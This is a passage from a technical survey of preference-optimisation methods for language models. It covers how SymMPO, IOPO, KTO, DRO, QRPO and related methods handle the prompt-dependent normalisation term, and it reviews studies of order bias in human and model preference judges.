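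Results on the other benchmarks were less consistent. On MMHal-Bench, the smaller model hallucinated in 42.7% of responses with SymMPO and 50.0% with mDPO, but the benchmark has only 96 images, so the difference is seven responses. On Object-HalBench, which tests for invented objects in long descriptions, DPO was clearly best, with hallucinations in 12.9% of responses, compared with 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is the machine-written captions used to build their training data, which were unreliable on fine detail.

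Removing the two-way loss from SymMPO lowered AMBER accuracy by 0.9 points, and removing the anchor lowered it by 3.1 points. No ablation replaced the two-way loss with an image contrast while keeping everything else the same, although that would give the most direct evidence about c.

The two-way loss also limits which second images one can use. SymMPO did better than mDPO with similar, cropped, noisy and synthetic second images, but not with black ones. Unlike an image contrast, which needs only the original response, a two-way loss needs a correct response to the second image, and a black image gives the model nothing to describe.

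### Retests on shared data

IC-VCO (2026), the two-image method of Deng and colleagues, removes c exactly. It also trains on single images, and it pulls the single-image preference probability towards the two-image one only when the two-image probability is above one half and higher than the single-image one.

For comparison, Deng and colleagues retrained earlier methods on two datasets. One was SymMPO's set with synthetic second images. The other was their own set of 19,453 edited images, in which an editing model changed one detail and left the rest largely intact. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks.

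| Method | What happens to the normalisation terms | LLaVA-Interleave, synthetic | LLaVA-Interleave, edited | LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic | LLaVA-OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | Cancel | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | Dropped in the image contrast | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| S-VCO | Dropped | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
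| SymMPO (reduced) | Cancel in the two-way loss | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | Cancel in the preference losses | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

The version of SymMPO tested here omits the ordinary DPO loss, which would have needed extra rejected responses. It beats mDPO in two columns and loses in two, by at most 0.2 points each time. S-VCO beats SymMPO on LLaVA-OneVision and loses to it on LLaVA-Interleave. Whether the terms cancel does not predict how the methods rank. S-VCO also scores below mDPO on LLaVA-Interleave, although Wu and colleagues had found it well ahead on that model, so the ranking depends on the data and the benchmarks.

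IC-VCO has the best average in every column, but it differs from the others in much more than its normalisation terms. On LLaVA-Interleave, about two thirds of its lead over the best baseline comes from one benchmark, BLINK. Some BLINK questions include several images, and IC-VCO trains on two images at a time, so this practice may explain part of the lead. On AMBER's questions about relations, IC-VCO with edited images scored 70.5, while the model scored 74.5 before preference training. Only 828 of the edited pairs changed a relation.

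Removing the anchor lowered the average with edited images from 63.35 to 61.15, below the averages for mDPO and SymMPO. No other ablation lowered it by more than 0.7 points. As in SymMPO, keeping the preferred response probable seems to matter more than any single contrast. Keeping it probable bears on how much probability the compared responses receive, which exact cancellation leaves ambiguous.

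Deng and colleagues call c an "uncontrollable offset" and estimate its practical effect indirectly. An image contrast without c scored 1.97 points below DPO with synthetic images and 0.56 points below it with edited ones. The smaller gap for edited images is consistent with more similar prompts having more similar partition functions. But DPO compares two responses to one image, and the image contrast compares one response under two images, so the model learns from different evidence. Synthetic images also often differ from photographs in style, so a model can satisfy the image contrast without using the detail in question.

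In a second test, which controlled for more, Deng and colleagues regrouped the same preference data from the two-image setting so that each comparison held the response fixed and changed only the instruction about which image to describe. The images and responses stayed the same, but the normalisation terms no longer cancelled. Performance fell by less than in the single-image test. They suggest that changing the instruction disturbs the model's predictions less than changing the image does.

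### Constructed comparisons between text prompts

Similar objectives for text date from 2024. IOPO, the double-difference method by Zhang and colleagues, uses two instructions that differ in some constraints, along with a correct response to each. Training aims to rank the group that pairs each instruction with its own response above the group with the responses swapped.

Zhang and colleagues trained two models on data derived from about 119,000 instructions. In their ablations they used the same four instruction–response combinations but grouped them differently. One version compared two responses to each instruction, so the terms cancelled. The other compared each response under two instructions and dropped the leftover. Averaging the eight scores reported for each model gives:

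| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| Same-instruction comparisons only | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| Cross-instruction comparisons only | 64.6 | 70.7 |
| IOPO | 66.7 | 72.0 |

This is one of the cleaner tests of the missing term, because the middle rows use nearly the same data. Without the term, scores were 0.6 points lower on Qwen and 0.1 higher on Llama, so the test shows no consistent harm from dropping it. IOPO scored higher than both versions. Its lead over the same-instruction version cannot come from cancellation, since the terms cancel in that version too.

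A possible reason is that the double difference in IOPO cancels any general advantage of one response over the other. Separate same-instruction losses require the matched response to have the higher reward under each instruction, even if one response is better written and would be a strong answer to either. The constructed labels contain no information about such an advantage.

Much of IOPO's reported gain over DPO comes from the data. On IFEval, whose constraints a program can check, the Llama model scored 71.5% after DPO and 78.2% after IOPO, but the same-instruction version reached 77.9%. IOPO also needed about twice as much memory as DPO and took 34 hours to train instead of 26.

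Relative Preference Optimization (RPO), by Yin and colleagues, constructs its comparisons more loosely, pairing responses from across a batch of prompts and weighting the pairs by prompt similarity. They trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. DPO won 72.3% of these comparisons. RPO won 68.4% when all pairs had equal weight, 69.9% when same-prompt pairs had 80% of the weight, and 78.5% when the weights were based on prompt similarity.

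Yin and colleagues conclude that contrasts are valuable between related prompts but not between unrelated ones. This fits the idea that similar prompts have similar partition functions, but the weights also multiply the score inside the logistic function, which has the same effect as changing β. With eight prompts and equal weights, the β for same-prompt comparisons falls from 0.1 to 0.0125. The weaker result could come from that change, from the dropped terms or from poor labels.

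The model may have seen few related prompts together, because a batch of eight dialogues drawn from 170,000 is unlikely to contain many on the same subject. Randomly reassigning the similarity weights among the other prompts in the batch would show whether relatedness matters. The reported win rates are all multiples of 1/512 to within rounding, which suggests 512 test prompts, or 256 with ties counted as half a win. If so, each rate has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, and the deficits of the simpler weightings are less certain than the gain from similarity weights. On forum-post summaries, the gain over DPO was only 1.2 points.

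### Judged comparisons and the probability of the prompt

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) propose Joint Preference Optimization, which asks annotators to compare responses across prompts. Annotators see two instructions, each with one response, and choose the response that better answers its own instruction. Their choices can provide information that constructed comparisons miss. In one example, annotators clearly preferred one of two responses that had each lost to an alternative under its own instruction. Relative Preference Optimization would not make this comparison, because it never compares two rejected responses.

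Human annotators agreed with one another less often on these judgements than on judgements of responses to the same instruction. Agreement was 62% compared with 69% for summaries, and 68.8% compared with 70.1% for dialogues.

The loss replaces the probability of a response given its prompt with the joint probability of both. In the notation used so far, each side of the comparison becomes

r̂(x,y) + β log( π(x) / π_ref(x) )

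where π(x) is the probability that the model would write the prompt x itself. Bansal and colleagues describe the second term as a correction for the prior probability of the instruction. It can also do the work of the missing normalisation term. Suppose the policy could choose prompts as well as responses, with a KL penalty on the joint distribution. The optimum would multiply the reference probability of each prompt–response combination by exp(r/β) and divide by a single constant Z for all prompts. Summing over responses gives

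β log( π(x) / π_ref(x) ) = β log Z(x) − β log Z

The constant β log Z cancels between any two prompts, and β log Z(x) is exactly what the implicit reward lacks.

In the earlier example with β = 1, the two prompts had partition functions of 6 and 1.5. If the reference model considers the prompts equally likely, the joint optimum gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The prompt terms are then 0.470 and −0.916, and their difference of 1.386, or ln 4, is the missing amount. The joint loss is therefore exact for an objective that also trains the model to favour prompts with high-reward answers. This objective leaves the optimal responses to each prompt unchanged.

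The cross-prompt data do not guarantee that training finds this solution. Bansal and colleagues kept one response for each instruction in these comparisons. The winning instruction-response pair can gain probability because the response becomes more likely or because the instruction does, and the comparison determines only the total. Bansal and colleagues also collected same-instruction comparisons, which determine how much of the total comes from the responses.

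With Mistral-7B, their method had a win rate 5.2 points above DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points above it on dialogues. DPO cannot use comparisons between different instructions, so these gains reflect new labels as well as a new loss. Training on the same labels with and without the prompt term would separate the two effects.

### The size of the missing term

None of these experiments measures the leftover term directly. Deng and colleagues explain that the reward is implicit and there are too many possible responses to enumerate. A direct measurement would need a reward from outside the policy and a small set of possible responses, as in a yes/no question.

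A calculation for such a question suggests why ablations might find little effect. Suppose a correct answer has reward 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference model answers correctly 90% of the time with the original image and 60% with the altered one. Then c is 0.23 at β = 1 but only 0.04 at β = 0.1, the value that Liu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues used. At β = 0.1, the initial weight of the pair should be 0.49 instead of 0.5.

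This happens because β log Z(x) approaches the reward of the best response that the reference model can produce as β shrinks. Two prompts that both have an excellent answer then have nearly equal normalisation terms, even if the reference model produces excellent answers less often for one of them. The difference c stays large when the best available answers differ in quality, for example when one image shows the requested detail clearly and the other is too blurred for any response to be fully correct. It can also matter when excellent answers are very rare under one prompt. If the reference model produces them 10,000 times less often for that prompt than for the other, c is still about 0.9 at β = 0.1.

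## Single-response feedback: learning, computing or approximating the prompt term

Much user feedback, such as a thumbs-up in a chat window, concerns a single response. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, argue that this pointwise feedback is cheaper and more abundant than preference pairs. If raters use one scale for all prompts, it also contains information about reward levels that same-prompt comparisons lack. But training a policy on it brings back the normalisation term.

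### One score and two unknowns

A single score gives a response's true reward, which is the sum of the optimal policy's implicit reward and the normalisation term. Both terms are unknown, and the prompt has no second response whose reward could be subtracted to cancel the normalisation term.

In the example with responses A, B and C and β = 1, suppose the only feedback is A's score of ln 2. A's optimal probability is 0.5 × 2 / Z(x), or 1/Z(x). If B and C have rewards of zero, Z(x) is 1.5 and A's probability should rise from 0.5 to 0.667. If B and C are as good as A, Z(x) is 2 and its probability should stay at 0.5. Knowing A's reward is therefore not enough to determine whether the policy should produce A more often.

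Given scores for A and B, knowing Z(x) would also determine the optimal probability of C, which comparisons of A and B leave open. If Z(x) is 1.5, the optimal probabilities of A and B are 0.667 and 0.2, so C must receive the remaining 0.133 even though nobody has scored it. This works because Z(x) depends on C's reward. When a prompt has many unscored responses, Z(x) determines their total probability but not how it divides among them.

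### Learning the term as a value function

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues, trains a second network, V(x), to predict the normalisation term. The policy and V together minimise the average of

½ ( r(x,y) − V(x) − r̂(x,y) )²

where r̂ is the policy's implicit reward. Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and V(x) = β log Z(x) are the only minimiser, provided that the dataset can contain exactly the responses that the reference model can produce. At a loss of zero, V(x) takes the place of the normalisation term in the formula for the optimal policy, and only one value makes the probabilities sum to one.

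Without C in the dataset, the argument fails. Any V of at least ln 1.3 then fits the scores of A and B perfectly, with probabilities

A: e⁻ⱽ, B: 0.3e⁻ⱽ, C: 1 − 1.3e⁻ⱽ

A V of 0.405 gives the optimal policy, and a V of 2.303 gives the policy that produces C 87% of the time. These are the same policies that comparisons of A and B allow. An error in DRO's prompt term therefore comes with an error in the undetermined probability of C, and vice versa.

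A prompt-level offset in the scores is still harmless if V can adapt to it. Richemond and colleagues show that the loss is half the variance of r − r̂ across a prompt's responses when V takes its best value for that prompt. For two responses, this variance is proportional to the squared gap between the true and implicit reward differences. With a fully flexible V, the loss therefore depends on the scores only through the reward differences within each prompt.

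With one response per prompt, the data contain no score differences between responses to the same prompt. Setting V(x) equal to the score and leaving the policy at the reference model gives a DRO loss of zero. DRO can learn from such data only if V cannot fit every prompt separately and has to generalise from one prompt to another.

Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong V. Let e(x) be the gap between V and its best value for the resulting policy π, and let μ be the distribution of responses in the dataset. Then

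| log( π(y|x) / π_opt(y|x) ) | ≤ (2/β) · max over y of | e(x) · ( 1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) |

If e(x) is 0.1 and no response is more than twice as likely under π as under μ, every probability is within a factor of 1.22 of its optimum at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 7.4. The bound shrinks to zero as π approaches μ. In ordinary online reinforcement learning, subtracting a value function only reduces gradient noise, because its contribution averages to zero over the policy's own responses. With responses from a fixed dataset, its contribution does not average to zero, so a wrong V biases the policy.

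The experiments used T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses. In one ablation, V took a single value for each batch, and the win rate against the starting model fell from 76.6% to 72.1%, so a prompt term that varies seems to help. Sharing one network between V and the policy lowered the win rate more, to 55.5%, so how V is fitted matters at least as much as including it.

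### Replacing the term with a reference point

KTO avoids estimating Z(x). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, base it on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each response carries a label of desirable or undesirable. With equal weight on both labels, the loss is

1 − σ( r̂(x,y) − βz₀ ) for a desirable response
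1 − σ( βz₀ − r̂(x,y) ) for an undesirable one

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model on that prompt. It is not log Z(x). In the three-response example the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 0.057, whereas log Z(x) is 0.405. But βz₀ is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses, so at the optimal policy

r̂(x,y) − βz₀ = r(x,y) − (average true reward of the policy's responses to x)

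For A, this is 0.288 − 0.057 = 0.231, which equals 0.693 − 0.462. An exact reference point would therefore suit raters who call a response desirable when it beats the model's usual answer to the same prompt, but not raters who apply one standard to all prompts, because they might approve every answer to an easy question.

In practice, KTO approximates its reference point z₀ because sampling from the policy during training is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, replace a negative average with zero, and use the result for the whole batch. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased. It also cannot correct for differences between prompts in the batch, because it is the same for all of them. When training follows fine-tuning on the same desirable responses, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting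 z₀ to zero.

Removing z₀ lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 53.5 to 49.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6 to 49.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Scores on two other benchmarks changed by 0.2 points or less. A shared reference point can therefore help, but the benefit cannot come from estimating each prompt's normalisation term.

KTO also does not recover the size of rewards from label frequencies. If a share p of raters call a response desirable, its average loss is

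p + (1 − 2p) · σ( r̂(x,y) − βz₀ )

With z₀ fixed, the expected loss falls as the implicit reward rises whenever p is above one half. The loss is therefore lowest at an infinite implicit reward whether 60% or 95% of raters approve the response. KTO's gradient fades for responses whose implicit reward strongly contradicts their label. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage when labels are noisy, but add that it can also prevent KTO from learning from examples that are difficult but correct.

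Their theorem on human values concerns rewards in the same equivalence class, which differ only by a prompt-level offset. It defines the value of a response as σ( β( r(x,y) − z₀(x) ) ). Two such rewards give the same optimal policy and the same Bradley–Terry preferences, but they can imply different values because z₀ stays fixed when the offset changes. With β = 1 and z₀ = 0, A and B have values of 0.667 and 0.5. Adding 5 to both rewards raises the values to 0.997 and 0.993. Someone who was indifferent to B would then be almost fully satisfied with either response, although the preference between them has not changed.

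The assumption about z₀ is essential, because a reference point that also rose by 5 would cancel the offset. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. Human judges preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's own in 72.9% of comparisons and DPO's in 62.1%, while GPT-4 preferred them in 65.2% and 60.0%. But the labels in that experiment came from preference pairs, with every winner marked desirable and every loser undesirable. They contain no more information about prompt-level offsets than the pairs do, so KTO could not have learned the offsets from them.

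KTO can nevertheless improve a model without any two responses to the same prompt. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations, a Mistral model trained with KTO on one response per prompt won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's answers. The untrained model won 52.5%, KTO with all responses won 65.2%, and DPO won 60.0%. The margins of error are nearly 4 points, so the ranking of the three trained models is uncertain. Because no prompt in the one-response version supplies a reward difference, the gain over the untrained model must come from patterns that the network shares across prompts.

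### Computing Z from quantiles

As the earlier arithmetic questions illustrated, Z(x) depends only on how the reference model's probability is distributed over rewards. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use this fact to compute it exactly. If R is the reward of a random response from the reference model, then

Z(x) = average of exp(R/β) = M(1/β)

where M(t), the average of exp(tR), is the moment generating function of R.

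Estimating this average from samples is usually infeasible at small β. If the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, exp(10R) grows so fast that nearly all of the average comes from rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, which a sample will almost never include. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would need around 10⁴⁰ samples.

Their method, QRPO, replaces the reward with one whose distribution is the same for every prompt. The quantile reward q(x,y) is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. If the original rewards vary continuously, a random reference response is equally likely to fall at any quantile, so q is uniform between 0 and 1. Its moment generating function gives

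Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( exp(1/β) − 1 )

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and the normalisation term β log Z is 0.770. QRPO trains the implicit reward of each response towards q − 0.770 with a squared-error loss:

| Quantile of the response | Target implicit reward | Target probability divided by reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.230 | 10.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.130 | 3.7 |
| 0.77 | 0.000 | 1.0 |
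| 0.50 | −0.270 | 0.07 |

Only the top 23% of reference responses become more likely, and the average quantile of the policy's responses rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Matrenok and colleagues note that this resembles drawing 1/β + 1 responses (11 here) and keeping the best one.

The closed form depends on rewards having a continuous distribution. In the three-response example, A has a quantile of 1, and B and C, which are tied, have 0.5. At β = 1, Z is then 0.5e + 0.5e^0.5, or 2.18, whereas the formula gives 1.72. The formula also fails for thumbs-up labels, which take only two values. Matrenok and colleagues provide a separate calculation for such cases.

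The term is easy to compute because quantiles discard the information that made it differ between prompts. Adding 5 to every reward for a prompt, doubling them, or applying any other increasing function leaves the quantiles unchanged. Same-prompt comparisons by an error-free judge would be enough to determine them, because q is the probability that y beats or ties a random response from the reference model. QRPO's target is the optimal policy for the quantile reward, which generally differs from the optimal policy for the original reward. Its implicit rewards can be compared across prompts because Z is now constant, but they measure rank relative to the reference model's responses to the same prompt, so the best possible answer to a question with no good answer scores as high as the best answer to an easy one.

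QRPO also needs more than the fixed dataset. Before training, developers sample responses from the reference model and score them with a reward model or a program. They then estimate a training response's quantile as the share of these samples that it scores at least as high as. With three samples, the estimate for a response near the median has a standard error of 0.29. At β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the target probability by a factor of about 18. However, the estimate is unbiased, so the squared-error loss can average such errors over many examples.

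QRPO's results improved steadily with more reference samples when the training responses came from the reference model, but one to three samples per prompt were enough when the responses came from a stronger model. Most of the stronger model's responses outscore everything the reference model produces, so even a few samples correctly place them near the top. This setting shows that QRPO can learn from good examples, but it is an easy test of how well QRPO measures quantiles.

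Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods and chose the best settings on separate validation data. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following that adjusts for response length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 49.8% of comparisons when trained on UltraFeedback with QRPO and 39.4% when trained on it with DPO. A Mistral model won 38.8% with either method. On programming problems, the average share of tests passed was 32.7% for QRPO and 30.2% for DPO.

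These gains do not show the effect of the prompt term alone. A third method, REBEL, fits differences in implicit reward to numerical reward differences, so the prompt term cancels but the size of each reward difference is kept. It passed 26.1% of the programming tests. However, QRPO differs from REBEL in two ways, because it uses single responses and replaces rewards with quantiles. Fitting pairs of responses to their quantile differences would show which change helped. QRPO and REBEL both showed much less length bias than DPO, so using numerical rewards seems to matter more for this bias than how the prompt term is treated.

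### Estimating Z from several responses

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, estimate the term from the scored responses already in the dataset. For each prompt, they add up

Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) · exp( r(x,y_j)/β )

over the observed responses only, and use β log Ẑ(x) where DRO would use V(x). This avoids training a second network, but it omits every response outside the dataset. If the dataset contains A and B but not C, Ẑ(x) is 1.3 instead of 1.5. The target probabilities become 0.769 for A and 0.231 for B, leaving nothing for C.

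The targets for the observed responses always sum to one, however few there are. With a single response, the factor exp(r/β) appears in both the numerator and Ẑ(x), so it cancels and the target probability is one whatever the score. Omitting the unobserved responses is a severe problem for language, where a handful of long responses may have a total reference probability close to zero. Taken literally, the loss then trains the policy to produce only those responses. The scores affect how the policy divides its probability among them, but no target keeps it near the reference model on other responses.

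Faye and colleagues tested the dependence on data by keeping 75%, 50% or 25% of the responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. They report a consistent decline on all measures. ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap with high-scoring reference answers, does decline steadily, from 0.348 with all responses to 0.344, 0.336 and 0.327 for Mistral-7B. GPT-4o's judgements follow a different pattern:

| Model | 25% of responses | 50% | 75% | All responses |
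|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-Small | 77.9 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 81.4 |
| FlanT5-Large | 82.0 | 84.2 | 86.9 | 85.8 |
| FlanT5-XL | 83.4 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.1 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

The figures are win rates in percent, and the column for all responses gives win rates against a model fine-tuned on examples. If the other columns use the same baseline, as the other ablations do, all four models did better with 75% of the responses than with all of them. With fewer than 75% of the responses, win rates fall, but discarding responses also removes training examples, so a worse estimate of Z(x) may not be the cause.

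UltraFeedback normally has four responses per prompt, so the 25% setting would leave about one, and the scores should have almost no influence on the targets. The win rates still remain between 78% and 85%, so much of the method's advantage may come from something other than the reward.

A separate ablation removed the normalisation term and kept all the responses. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 88.6% to 86.7% and FlanT5-Small's from 81.4% to 76.9%. A prompt-dependent correction therefore appears to help, even though this one is a poor estimate of β log Z(x).

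### Pairwise and pointwise objectives on the same pairs

A pointwise objective can also use preference pairs, by raising the score of each winner and lowering the score of each loser separately. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared objectives of this kind with pairwise ones such as DPO. Each method started from a fine-tuned model and had its own β, and the comparison covered at least six values of β and four learning rates in each setting. The main experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, with further tests on Mistral and, for mathematics, Qwen.

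The most direct contrast is between two methods that score a response by its log-odds, s = log( π/(1 − π) ), with probabilities normalised for length. With β included, their losses on a pair are

ORPO: −log σ( βs_w − βs_l )
ASFT: −log σ( βs_w ) − log σ( −βs_l )

A prompt-level offset in s cancels in ORPO but not in ASFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that, across all the methods, quality depended most on whether the objective was pairwise or pointwise, and little on whether log-odds replaced DPO's log-ratio. After tuning, no method clearly beat DPO.

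They attribute the gap to prompt-specific biases in the data, citing tightly controlled experiments and observations on real data. Such a bias can interfere if, for example, the winner and loser have true rewards of 3 and 1 on an easy prompt, and −1 and −3 on a hard one. A pairwise objective can use these rewards as scores because the winner leads by 2 on both prompts, but a pointwise objective cannot, because the loser on the easy prompt is above zero and the winner on the hard one is below it.

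A model with enough capacity can learn to subtract 2 on the easy prompt and add 2 on the hard one. The scores are then 1 and −1 on both, and the pointwise objective works. If a model can only multiply all four rewards by a common factor, the pointwise logistic loss is lowest at a factor of about 0.45, which shrinks the winner's lead from 2 to 0.9. The pairwise loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the factor grows. Prompt-level offsets that cancel in comparisons can therefore use up capacity that the model needs for reward differences.

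An actual policy of any capacity can raise the implicit rewards of both responses to a prompt only by taking probability from other responses, so a prompt-level shift can change what the model produces.

Gorbatovski and colleagues report that the methods differ mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty, which we would expect if limited model capacity caused the difference. On an easy task, the model can learn both the offsets and the differences, and on a very hard one it may not learn the differences under either objective.

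These results conflict with the finding of Ethayarajh and colleagues that KTO, a pointwise objective, often beats DPO on the same pairs. Tuning differences may explain part of the conflict, since Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly used DPO's default learning rate for every method. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test feedback that was pointwise from the start. Developers with pairs can choose a pairwise or pointwise objective, but those with isolated scores have no second response to cancel an offset.

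### Learned partition functions in online training

FlowRL and some other recent work, including a study of program-verifiable rewards, learn or use Z(x) during online training. If a poor estimate of Z(x) led the policy in the three-response example to produce C 87% of the time, the policy would soon sample C and receive its low score, which would correct both the estimate and the policy. A fixed dataset without C cannot provide that correction. Success in online training therefore shows that a network can track Z(x) when it receives scores for the policy's current responses, but not that a fixed set of scored responses determines Z(x).

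## Studies of preference labels: order effects, disagreement and the Bradley–Terry model

The identification proofs assume that a judge's choices depend only on the prompt and the two responses. In practice, the order of the responses and the instruction given to the judge may also affect these choices, and the choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Studies of human and language-model labels give some idea of how large these departures are.

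### Order bias that varies by prompt

Suppose that a judge favours whichever response comes first, by an amount b(x) that depends on the prompt. If d is the reward difference between A and B, the log-odds of choosing A are

d + b(x) when A comes first
d − b(x) when A comes second

A prompt-level offset cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other because it raises both equally. The order effect b(x) also depends only on the prompt, but it remains after subtraction because it helps only one response. If the data always list A first, they determine only the sum of the quality difference and the order effect, d + b(x), and any division of that sum between the two fits equally well.

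Showing the pair in both orders gives two equations for the two unknowns. With d = 0.4 and b(x) = 0.6, A wins 73.1% of the time when shown first and 45.0% when shown second, which correspond to log-odds of 1.0 and −0.2. Half their sum is the reward difference, 0.4, and half the gap between them is the order bias, 0.6.

Randomising the order does not solve the problem if nobody records it. The table shows the result of pooling both orders when they are equally common, with d fixed at 0.4.

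| Order bias b(x) | A wins when first | A wins when second | A wins overall | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 73.1% | 45.0% | 59.1% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 91.7% | 16.8% | 54.2% | 0.17 |

The inferred reward difference keeps the right sign but shrinks as the order bias grows. The DPO loss includes only the winner and the loser, so it pools the presentation orders. If b(x) varies between prompts, the same true difference looks larger on some prompts than on others, much as if β varied by prompt.

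The two-equation solution also assumes that being shown first helps both responses equally. If it added 0.6 to the log-odds for A but only 0.2 for B, the log-odds of preferring A would be 1.0 with A first and 0.2 with B first, and half their sum would be 0.6 instead of the true difference of 0.4.

### Measured order effects

People may have little order bias on average. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), human judges who saw responses in random order chose the second one almost exactly half the time. Opposite biases on different prompts could still cancel out in this average, such as 0.6 on half the prompts and −0.6 on the other half. Three language models judged the same data and all favoured the second response, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing it more than 60% of the time.

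Other model judges favour the first response. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, showed each pair in both orders. The judges chose the first response in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second in both orders in 4.2%. The bias was stronger when they judged relevance than when they judged naturalness. Reversing the order does not remove biases that depend on the text itself. In nine of twelve combinations of judge and generator, the judge favoured responses from its own or a related model by 5 to 11 percentage points.

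The size of the order effect varies widely. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which a model chose between two texts. Depending on the run, the model chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time. In the median run, order decided 40% of the items. One model judged the same kind of material twice on one day and chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other, so a correction estimated from one run may not suit the next. By contrast, 12 of the 15 models in *PerSo* (2026), a test of judgements about persuasion, chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time.

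*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that a model judge agreed with people 63.0% of the time when the response people had chosen came first, and 69.3% of the time when it came second. If every pair had the same reward difference, these figures would imply a bias of 0.14 in log-odds towards second place.

An additive bias should matter most when the responses are close in quality. At b(x) = 0.6, order changes which response usually wins when d is 0.4, but when d is 3 the better response wins 97% of the time in one order and 92% in the other. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that position bias in models that compare speech clips did grow as the quality gap narrowed. The direction of the bias also depended on the question. GPT-4o-Audio favoured the first clip when judging quality, but when judging speaking rate it called the second clip faster in both orders in 49.2% of cases.

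In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give more detailed evidence that the bias depends on the question. They asked models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. For each kind of item, they collected 20,000 choices, using 200 pairs in both orders and 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" The table gives the share of choices that went to the first-listed item.

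| Model | Numbers | Names | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 82% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 52% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 51% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48% | 51% | 39% |

Each paraphrase tended to have a similar order effect across datasets. A wording that made Gemini 2.5 Flash favour the first-listed name usually made it favour the first-listed city too, and Blumer and colleagues found similar correlations for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Commands such as "Please indicate which…" shifted choices towards the first option more than other wordings did.

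The "prompts" in this study are wordings of the judge's question, not user requests to a chatbot. A labelling project that uses one wording throughout would hold this part of the bias constant. If it also randomised and recorded the order, it could estimate a single order term from the whole dataset without showing every pair twice. The differences between columns are harder to remove. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strong order bias for names and almost none for cities under the same 50 wordings, so one correction for all subjects would be wrong for at least some of them.

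Order bias can also pass into a trained evaluator. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that read both replies together. It scored 94.9% when the preferred reply always came first and 19.2% when the replies were swapped. In 75.8% of pairs it favoured the first reply in both orders. In the rest it judged by content and was right about four times in five. The evaluator had trained on replies in random order, which balances the bias across examples but doesn't remove it from each score. A DPO model's implicit reward cannot contain an order term because it scores each reply separately, but order bias in the training labels can still shrink its reward differences.

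### Why one label per pair cannot test the Bradley–Terry form

If the labels have no order bias and a prompt has only two responses, the data contain one winning frequency. The Bradley–Terry model can match any frequency between zero and one by adjusting its one reward difference, so it fits perfectly even if the judge chooses by a completely different rule. With one label per pair, the frequency itself is unknown, because a response could win once whether its true winning frequency is 51% or 99%.

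A test of the Bradley–Terry model requires at least three responses to the same prompt, compared in all three pairs. The model must then fit three frequencies with only two independent reward differences. In the earlier example, two frequencies of 70% required the third to be 84.5%, but the third was 80%. Detecting that gap at two standard errors takes about 660 labels for each of the three pairs.

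Several studies instead count cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) varied the order of the responses and found a rate of 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two common preference datasets.

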